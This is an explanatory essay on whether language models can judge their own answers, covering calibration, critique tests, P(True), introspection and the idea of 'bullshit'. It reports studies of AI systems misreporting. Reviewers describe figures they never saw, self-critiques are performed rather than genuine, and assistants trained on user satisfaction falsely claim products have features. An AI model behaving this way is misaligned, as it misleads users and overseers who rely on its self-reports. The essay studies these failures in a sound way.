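# Can a language model judge its own output? Self-assessment, real errors and the effect of fluent prose

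## What counts as a trustworthy self-assessment

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People who use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, often ask the same model to check its answer or rate how certain it is. The model will nearly always produce a reply. Self-assessment is any statement a model produces about the quality or correctness of its own output. If it were reliable, it would save a great deal of work, because people could check only the answers the model marked as doubtful, and a program running unattended could stop before acting on a mistake. Unreliable self-assessment is arguably worse than none, because it can reassure readers who might otherwise have checked the answer themselves.

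### How a model writes an answer, and then a critique

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually a likelier one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token. The resulting model can only continue a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and fragments of what looks like a calendar. To turn the model into an assistant, developers train it on examples of instructions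 and good replies. They then collect people's preferences between alternative replies and train the model to produce the kind people prefer, a stage that Lambert describes as largely about style. A newer stage uses problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one.

Preference training and training on checked answers can affect self-assessment quite differently. A person comparing two critiques may be unable to tell which is correct but can easily tell which sounds more careful, so preference training can reward critiques for sounding careful. Training on checked answers can reward actual checking, because catching mistakes leads to more right answers. In its basic form, though, this reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the model's remarks about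 that answer are true.

When a user asks a model to critique its own answer, the same model receives the question, the answer and the request as one long text, and predicts what comes next. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RealCritic*, a benchmark for critiques, that the critic and the author then share the same knowledge and possibly the same biases. If the model made an error because it lacked some knowledge, it still lacks that knowledge when it looks for the error. It is more likely to catch a slip, since it now has the whole answer to work from and may go through a step that it skipped the first time.

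### Five forms of self-assessment

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gives 398. The right answer is 408. The model can assess its work in five forms:

- a confidence figure: "I am 90% sure";
- a verdict: "The answer is incorrect";
- a written critique: "17 × 4 is 68, not 58, so the total is ten too low";
- a revision: "408";
- a report of what it did: "I checked the product by a second method".

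Researchers usually get a confidence figure by asking the model for one. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had models rate their confidence in each answer out of 100, and prompted them to reflect on their certainty without reworking the problem. A related method, P(True), uses the probability that the model assigns to its answer being true. A verdict is coarser than a confidence figure because it only judges the answer right or wrong. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how models acquire and use knowledge, sorts verdicts into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the model judged it right. Unlike either of these, a report describes what the model did, so it can be false even when the answer is right. For example, a model may say it used a second method when it didn't.

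One model can give all five about the same answer, and they need not agree. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), language models reviewed scientific papers in which the researchers had planted wrong numbers. The reviewers quoted the wrong numbers but lowered their scores only a little. For two of the three models, Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the ordinary difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Anyone who read only the scores would conclude that the reviewers had missed the errors. A model can also make a correction without giving a critique. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its final answer) and found that models could still reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

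### Calibration and discrimination

The theory is clearest for confidence figures, which can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But a reader who already knows the model's track record learns nothing from the figure about any single answer, and can't use it to decide which of two answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 0.6. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the opposite case, a participant who puts 100% on every right answer and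 99% on every wrong one. These scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, despite terrible calibration. This second fault is milder because a user can learn that 99% means "wrong", but can never learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by a constant 70%.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighting by group size. A low ECE is good, but a model can achieve one even if its stated confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines one model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Another is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong.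 Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, a poor score, even though readers could tell from its stated confidence exactly which answers to trust.

A good overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on some kinds of case. For one multilingual model working in Portuguese, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.045 overall and 0.312 on cases about dates and times, though part of that gap arises because ECE tends to be higher in small groups. Good calibration and the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones may not go together. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* compared eleven small models and found that those better at telling them apart tended to be worse calibrated.

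The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones have 70 and 50. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect signal scores 1. Ties count as half, so a constant confidence of 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

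An AUROC of 0.83 can still fall far short of what a user needs. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, many of them from models of GPT-4's generation. They then simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of them, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

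Both measures also depend on knowing which answers were right. Cacioli had to revise an earlier version of the study because its automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the model whose confidence signal had ranked as the most informative dropped to third of four.

### Two critics and a hundred answers

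A verdict or critique can be scored in much the same way, by treating it as a flag. Suppose a model has written 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and two critics review them. Each critic's hit rate is the share of the 30 wrong answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the 70 right answers it flags.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Right answers flagged, of 70 | 14 | 42 |
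| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of error after a flag | 24/38 = 63% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Chance of error after silence | 6/62 = 10% | 12/40 = 30% |

Before any critique, the chance that a given answer is wrong is 30%. A flag from Critic A raises it to 63%, and no flag lowers it to about 10%. With Critic B, it stays at 30% whether or not the answer is flagged. Someone who follows up all of B's flags will check 60 answers and find 18 errors, the same number they would find on average in 60 answers chosen at random. This would be true even if B's flags were very well written, named a specific step, explained the principle at stake and suggested a remedy.

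What counts is the ratio of the two rates. The odds of error after a flag equal the odds before it, multiplied by the hit rate over the false-alarm rate. For Critic A that is 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, or 63%. For Critic B the ratio is 1 and nothing moves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a related measure from psychology, d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate), where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Critic A scores 1.68 and Critic B scores 0. (Studies of confidence often turn the terms round, so that a hit is high confidence on a right answer. The d′ comes out the same.)

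Plain accuracy is a poor substitute, because a critic that approves everything is right in 70 cases out of 100 without catching any errors. Critic A is right in 80 and Critic B in 46.

By the same formula, a critic's flag is weaker evidence of error when the model is strong. If only 5 answers in 100 are wrong, Critic A is just as skilled as before, but an answer it flags now has only a 17% chance of being wrong, so most of the answers it flags will be correct.

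### Genuine and performed self-critique

The content of genuine self-critique, like Critic A's output, depends on whether and where the work is wrong, while performed self-critique, like Critic B's, would read much the same either way. This working distinction is a matter of degree. If a critic with a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 55% reports an error, the chance that the work is wrong rises only from 30% to about 34%. The distinction is also not about what, if anything, goes on in the model as it writes. Three tests help to show how genuine a critique is. Much of the work on them uses critiques of other people's writing, but they apply equally to a model's critiques of its own.

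One test of a critique is whether it changes when the error is removed. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran the reverse test in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, adding errors to 133 accepted AI papers. Their software made flawed copies, where for instance a method that had beaten certain rivals was now said to beat every existing model, and control copies with harmless changes such as British spelling. Reviewing systems built mostly on models from 2024 and 2025 then reviewed all the copies. The flawed copies did not receive significantly lower scores, harsher comments or more remarks about soundness than the controls. The method was able to detect a difference, since it clearly picked out a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and marked the paper down.

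Newer models do catch planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Models caught the early versions so easily that the errors had to be made subtler, often by deleting text. But planted errors alone measure only hits, as the paper acknowledges, so Critic B would find 60 of the 100 and look quite capable.

The clearest case of performed critique is in Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*. Two older open models reviewed 165 conference submissions, sometimes with the figures and sometimes with the text alone. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received. Text-only scores averaged 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Adding a sentence to the prompt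 that told the models to cross-check claims raised the share of planted errors they found from 12% to 22%, so they had missed some errors because they had not checked for them.

A trustworthy critique must identify where the error is, because a critic may detect that something is wrong, or guess, and still blame the wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the earliest wrong step, if any. A model must name that step or answer that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of its accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and on sound ones (b), so a critic that approves everything scores zero, as does one that objects to everything. In the hardest set of problems, the experts found a wrong step in 52% of the solutions that reached the right final answer, so an objection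 to a solution with a right answer is not always a false alarm.

A critic can locate an error correctly and still misunderstand it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a critic that picked out the same step the experts had marked in a problem about handshakes, but misunderstood what was wrong with it and changed the answer to 22, when the correct answer was 12.

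Tang and colleagues test whether acting on a critique improves the work, scoring each critique by whether the corrected solution is right. They distrusted verdicts because, when people read critiques from an older benchmark, 26% of the critiques combined a correct verdict with poor analysis. Under their own method, a model can ignore its critique and solve the problem again, so they adjusted the prompt and added a check to limit this. For the same reason, a fair comparison should include a second attempt without a critique.

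Results on models' own work show why the test is needed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the double-checks that reasoning models often write after reaching an answer, with phrases like "wait" and "let me check". In DeepSeek-R1, the checks corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. In QwQ, they corrected none and made three right answers wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively. When the researchers prompted the two older models to look for the cause of a failure, the models corrected 43 of 62 wrong answers. But the experiment included only answers known to be wrong, so it could not show how many right answers the same prompt would damage.

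*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that reflection raised pass rates, but 85% of the reflection attempts repeated the original category of failure. One model, o4-mini, fluently restated the rule against copying existing test questions while choosing a question that the rule excluded.

### Fluency and perplexity

Fluency is how smooth and easy to read a text is for a human reader. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Language models can easily produce fluent answers, whether right or wrong, and fluent critiques.

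Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)),

where the sum runs over all N tokens. If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average logarithm is −1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each point. Low perplexity means that the text is familiar to that model. Another model may find the same text strange.

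People sometimes use "fluent" to mean both easy for a person to read and predictable to a model. Text often has both properties, but not always. The licence terms at the top of a software file are tiresome to read but highly predictable to a model whose training text contained thousands of copies. A plain sentence with an unexpected house number is easy to read, but the number is hard for a model to predict. Neither property guarantees truth. A popular myth told in simple words is false even though it is easy to read and predictable.

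A model's own output tends to be familiar to it, errors included, because the software mostly picks likely tokens. This is one possible explanation for self-preference, a model's tendency as a grader to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. Familiarity is still some evidence of correctness. Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as a confidence signal (perplexity is the exponential of its negative) and called it a "fluency measure", meaning familiarity to the model. In four small open models, it separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85.

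## Arguments for and against a model knowing its own errors

Some theoretical arguments suggest that a model should be able to detect its own errors, and others suggest that it shouldn't. None is conclusive, because each depends on a premise that is true of only some errors. But their predictions differ, so experiments can test them.

### Checking can be easier than producing

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. To factorise 8,633 by hand, a person might have to try 24 primes to find one that divides it, but checking that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes a single multiplication. Proofs are similar. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes producing a proof as constructing a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion, and checking one as testing whether a given chain is valid. Someone who could never have found the chain may still be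 able to test each deduction, and the same could be true of a model.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a version of this for a scorer that rates an answer by how much training has raised its probability. Suppose training raises the model's chance of writing a correct proof from one in a billion to two in a billion, and lowers its chance of writing wrong proofs. The scorer will rate the correct proof above the wrong ones, even though the model will almost never write it.

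A more general result comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They turn a model into a judge by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They then consider how this judge would do on an equal mixture of valid texts and errors picked at random, and prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ,

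where V is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is only about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model gives wrong birthdays 20% of the time, the judge is wrong on at most about 10% of the mixture.

This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the judge only has to reject errors picked at random, most of which the model would rarely write. Suppose the model gives one particular wrong date a probability of 30%. The judge accepts that date because 30% is far above the threshold of 1/364, yet it is also the wrong date the model is most likely to give. The argument therefore holds only if the check draws on something other than what produced the error. Multiplying 89 by 97 meets this condition, but checking an obscure birthday means consulting the same memory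 again.

Even so, recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Those rates would make it a slightly better critic than Critic A. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model may be worse at rejecting a wrong score it has just produced itself.

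*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Each model's verdicts on its steps were right more often than the steps themselves were. If a model had approved every step, the two rates would have been equal, so this is some evidence of real checking. But the comparison favours weak solvers, because a model that got 30% of its steps right could judge 70% of them correctly by rejecting them all.

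If the argument from easy checking is right, self-critique should work best on calculations, proofs and code, and worst on isolated facts.

### Good predictions need good probabilities

During its first stage of training, a model incurs a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a sentence continues one way 60% of the time and another way 40%. A model that gives these continuations 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives them 90% and 10% averages 0.98. Overconfidence raises the average penalty, so training should reduce it. Kalai and colleagues show that if their δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the penalty, so a model that has finished learning should have a small δ. They also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated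 on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (later training by reward) and less so afterwards.

A δ of zero doesn't mean that a model can report when it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero, and it would be useless for separating truth from error. The probabilities also predict what people write, whether or not it is true. If 80% of the people who write about a subject repeat a myth, the best prediction gives the myth a probability of 80%.

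Even a model with good token probabilities may not report its confidence accurately, because "I am 60% sure" is itself text that the model has to predict. For the figure to be accurate, the model needs a way to turn its uncertainty into words, and the training penalty doesn't directly encourage that. So this argument suggests that token probabilities will be fairly good, especially before reinforcement learning, but has little bearing on verbal confidence. It also gives a reason to look for confidence signals inside the model.

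### What a second pass adds

A model reviewing its own work has the whole answer to work from, and it can spend more computation on a doubtful step or try another method.

Two examples from Kalai and colleagues show when further work on an answer might help. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. More work can fix this error because the question contains everything needed to count the Ds. They also asked V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Rereading those answers would not supply the correct date.

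The three different dates suggest that the model didn't know the birthday, since it would presumably have repeated a date it knew. But a critic that sees only one of the dates can't make that comparison. On this argument, a second look should improve counting and calculation much more than recall, and for recall, comparing several fresh answers should be more useful than rereading one.

### The same weights write the answer and the critique

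A model reviewing its own output has the same false beliefs it had when writing, because it uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If this argument is right, a model will catch its slips but approve its misconceptions, and a different model will catch more of those misconceptions.

Davidson and colleagues found evidence against the strongest form of the argument, which assumes that the weights contain one belief about each matter and that any question will draw it out. They taught models an invented fact, then trained them on a new answer to replace the old one. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both when asked to check a proposed answer. Commercial models showed a milder form of this with the weekly American music chart. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.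 A model can therefore disagree with its own answer, but in these cases the models were more permissive when checking answers than when giving them.

Using a second model with different weights does not guarantee an independent critic either. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time on stock-market closing prices, but their errors coincided at over twice the rate expected by chance. Some of this overlap may occur because certain prices are hard for any model. But models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, and can pick up the same mistakes from it.

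### Learning the form of criticism, and what raters reward

Models learn from text that is full of reviews, corrections, apologies and marked homework. The text also includes people's descriptions of their own thinking, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may therefore make up claims about their mental states. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It listed six steps, including jotting down words and reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, but a human poet might have written the same description.

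Imitating good critics requires some of their skill. In the training text, a note about a wrong sign in line 3 usually follows work that has a wrong sign in line 3, so a model has to find the error to predict "3" and not "5". But only a few tokens in a critique depend on finding the error. A model can predict the rest, such as the polite opening and the general advice, without studying the work. It will therefore probably learn how critiques are worded sooner and more reliably than it learns to find errors, and it will write much the same critique when the error is removed.

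Preference training could make this worse. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human preferences reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. That is too strong, because raters who notice an error will usually mark the answer down. The argument holds only if raters often can't spot errors, which is more plausible for a long legal memo than for a sum. In that case, critiques should be most misleading on work that raters find hard to check. There is experimental evidence that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing.

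### The exam argument

A model might also be uncertain without its answer showing it. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students guessing in an exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Of ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

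They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and stating this in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. One that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

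The scoring method can change which model looks better. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two of its models on short factual questions, without web search. The last three rows of the table show those figures with different penalties applied.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
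| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The guessing model scores higher than the cautious one only when errors carry no penalty. Under either penalty, even the cautious model would have scored higher by never answering, since fewer than half of its answers were right. These penalties are hypothetical, and a model told about one might have abstained more often.

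The exam argument assumes that a model has a usable estimate of p, so it can't show that one exists. It also assumes that developers tune their models to score well on such tests. If both assumptions hold, models should abstain more when the question states a penalty for wrong answers. They might also give a fair estimate of their confidence when asked for it separately, because the usual tests reward only the answer.

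### Can a self-report be introspection?

Some self-assessments, such as "I am 90% sure" or "I checked this by a second method", are about the model and not only about the text it has written. People normally have a special way of knowing such things about themselves, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise without having to watch their own behaviour.

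Comșa and Shanahan propose a less strict standard, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They point out that, on some philosophical accounts, people also infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's. The model's description in the elephant poem example fails this test because it most likely came from imitating human writers.

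Their example of a report that passes concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". The setting affected the sentence, which led to the answer, so the setting and the answer were causally linked.

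*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition of introspection is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can report his fever correctly, but he hasn't introspected. The paper requires introspection to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

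Song and colleagues then tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a crazy sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their judgements of their own temperature were no more accurate than other models' judgements, and neither were more accurate than guessing. This is evidence against the models meeting even the lighter standard, which requires the report to be accurate.

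In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova compares the temperature reports to a person rereading their own paragraph and deciding they must have been anxious when they wrote it, which a stranger could also infer from the text. She adds that a person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether someone else is the hungry one, whereas a model judging from text could be judging another model's text. She also argues that introspection needs a subject who persists over time, which a chat history doesn't provide.

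Some evidence of privileged access comes from other tasks. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan describe the effect as small and limited to short tasks.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for finding mistakes in a text, because a model can find a wrong step by reading it, whether or not that counts as introspection. Privileged access matters more for confidence figures and for reports of work that isn't shown in the text. A model with privileged access to its own uncertainty should predict its errors better than an equally capable model that sees only the question and the answer, which can be tested.

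### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that such speech needn't be impulsive, but that the motive guiding it is unconcerned with how things really are.

James Humphries is one of three philosophers who applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, he calls an utterance soft bullshit if it is produced without regard for the truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker is also trying to deceive people about what they are doing. Soft bullshit requires no intentions, so it is the easier charge to bring against a language model, and it describes performed self-critique well.

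*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues in reply that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. This objection is stronger against the charge of hard bullshit than soft. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives a more useful reply. It argues that models with suitable guardrails need not bullshit, and that whether a given model does depends on how it is made. On this view, researchers can measure bullshit in each model instead of passing one verdict on all of them.

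In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose such a measure. They estimate a model's belief in a statement from the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and record whether the model asserts the statement. Their index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and assertion. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts only the first and third, the index is about 0.86. A consistent liar, who denies the first two and asserts the others, also scores about 0.01, as Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit requires.

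They applied it to small Llama models acting as shopping assistants, before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285. When the assistant had no information about a feature that the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 85% of replies, up from 21% before the training. When it had been told that the feature was missing, it made the claim in 68% of replies, up from 12%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The training was unusually narrow and the models are old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. But the result supports Fisher's view that indifference depends on how developers train a model, and it suggests that a model can assess itself falsely even when its own probabilities favor the right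 answer.

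## Tests of stated confidence against correct answers

If a model's probabilities can favour the right answer while its words do not, test results can depend on which one researchers measure. Some tests take confidence from the probabilities the model computes. Others use verbal confidence, a number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. Both kinds of test compare the model's confidence in hundreds or thousands of answers with whether those answers match an answer key.

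### P(True) and the conditions it needed

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all before any preference training.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, measuring the probability that the model gave to each option's letter. The largest model was well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But the prompt had to list the options with letters, because otherwise a model divides its probability among different wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely, which suggests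 that ranking several options is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

P(True) requires the harder judgement. The model first writes an answer to a question, for example that George Washington was the first president. In a new prompt, the researchers show it the question with this proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". The researchers read this probability directly instead of having the model write a verdict.

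Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short programs and predicting the last word of a passage. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

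The conditions were favourable, though. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Calibration became reasonable when the prompt included 20 examples from the same test, but the examples helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. The best results came from also showing the model five of its own answers to the question. In one illustration, the model judges whether "James Monroe" correctly names the third US president after seeing these five answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Jefferson, the right answer, appears twice and Monroe once, so the list shows how much the model's answers vary. Someone who types "are you sure?" into a chatbot supplies neither the examples nor the five answers. Showing the model its own answers also helped less when they were long,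 such as programs and worked solutions.

Two other findings qualify the claim in the paper's title. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are cruder. A model that had gone through preference training also looked badly calibrated. Rescaling its probabilities, which a chatbot's users can't do, largely fixed this on three tests.

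### A second look compared with cheaper signals

P(True) requires running the model a second time, and the probabilities from the first run may already be a good enough guide. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared the two in five small open models, using questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

Software added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, so the models didn't have to write answers. LL-SUM picks the option with the highest total. LL-AVG first divides each total by the number of tokens, so that options aren't penalized for being long. Both methods turn the scores into probabilities and use the chosen option's probability as the confidence. For the self-check, Phalod showed the model the answer that LL-AVG had picked and measured P(True). The table gives the AUROC of each signal,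 where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Science: LL-AVG | Science: self-check | Science: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
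| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On the science questions, the self-check worked very well for Qwen-7B. If a user discarded the least confident answers until no more than 10% of the rest were wrong, the self-check would leave 46% of the answers, LL-SUM 33% and LL-AVG about 1%. On TruthfulQA, LL-SUM, which needs no second run, beat the self-check for all five models. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.36 means that it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. When Phalod described the task to Qwen-1.5B as auditing an answer, the model's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.55 to 0.62.

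This is roughly what we would expect for popular myths if the argument from shared weights is right. Phalod notes that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The self-check may also look better than it is because of how the answers were chosen. Qwen-7B might have answered some science questions correctly if it had written its own reply, and in those cases it was catching LL-AVG's mistake rather than its own. The results for Phi-2 hint at this. Its self-check had a higher AUROC than LL-SUM, but after discarding the least confident fifth of the answers, 39% of the rest were wrong, against 33% for LL-SUM, probably because LL-SUM picks its own answers and picked more of them correctly. The DeepSeek model got only 28% of the science questions right, little better than guessing, so its poor self-checks there may be due more to the set-up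 than to the model.

### What verbal confidence predicts

Chatbot users can rarely see a model's probabilities, so they must often rely on its stated confidence, which carries some information about whether an answer is correct. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) sorted each model's answers into low, medium and high confidence, using the confidence it stated before and after solving the problem. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, with exceptions in some models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested whether models could predict their success on whole tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted their successes better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. Several models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task.

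*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares the stated confidence of 33 frontier models across subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional knowledge and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. The reverse might be expected if answers that are easier to check are also easier to judge, but a model can state its confidence without checking its answer.

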